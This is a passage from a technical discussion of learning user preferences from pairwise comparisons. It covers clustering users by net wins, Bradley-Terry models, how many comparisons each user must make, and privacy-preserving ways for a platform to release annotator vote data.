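Clustering makes better use of short records by pooling users with similar preferences. Wu and colleagues first calculate each user's net wins for every item, meaning the number of times the user chose it minus the number of times they rejected it. This lets them compare two users who never judged the same pair. For example, if one prefers A to B and the other prefers A to C, both have a net win for A. Their algorithm then groups users with similar net wins and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group. They prove that the fitted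 scores remain accurate even if the algorithm puts a few users in the wrong group.

When the numbers of users and items are similar, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly with the square of the number of types and only slowly with the number of items. But the constants in the proof are too loose to guide a real project. With two equally common types, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the guarantee requires over 330,000 comparisons per user. *One for All* (2022) instead pools information by assuming that all users share one measure of how far apart the items are, while each user has their own preferences. It works out how many comparisons each user must make to identify both the measure and the preferences.

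Clustering annotators requires labels that persist long enough to build up a useful record. A label that changes each session limits what outsiders can learn because it doesn't link an annotator's sessions, but it also prevents an analyst from checking whether a preference lasts. Even data from one session can be sensitive if it includes prompts.

A platform that knows who voted could support the variance calculation without releasing such records. For each repeated pair, it could publish four counts: how many people chose A twice, B twice, A then B, and B then A. These counts give J₁ and J₂ directly and contain no prompts or voting histories. The platform would have to withhold very small counts, because a count of one could expose a single person's choices. For analysts who need individual records, it could group each person's judgements in twos and give each group a new random label. That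 would preserve some links between different pairs, but outsiders wouldn't have the full records they would need to estimate one person's reliability or group people by taste.
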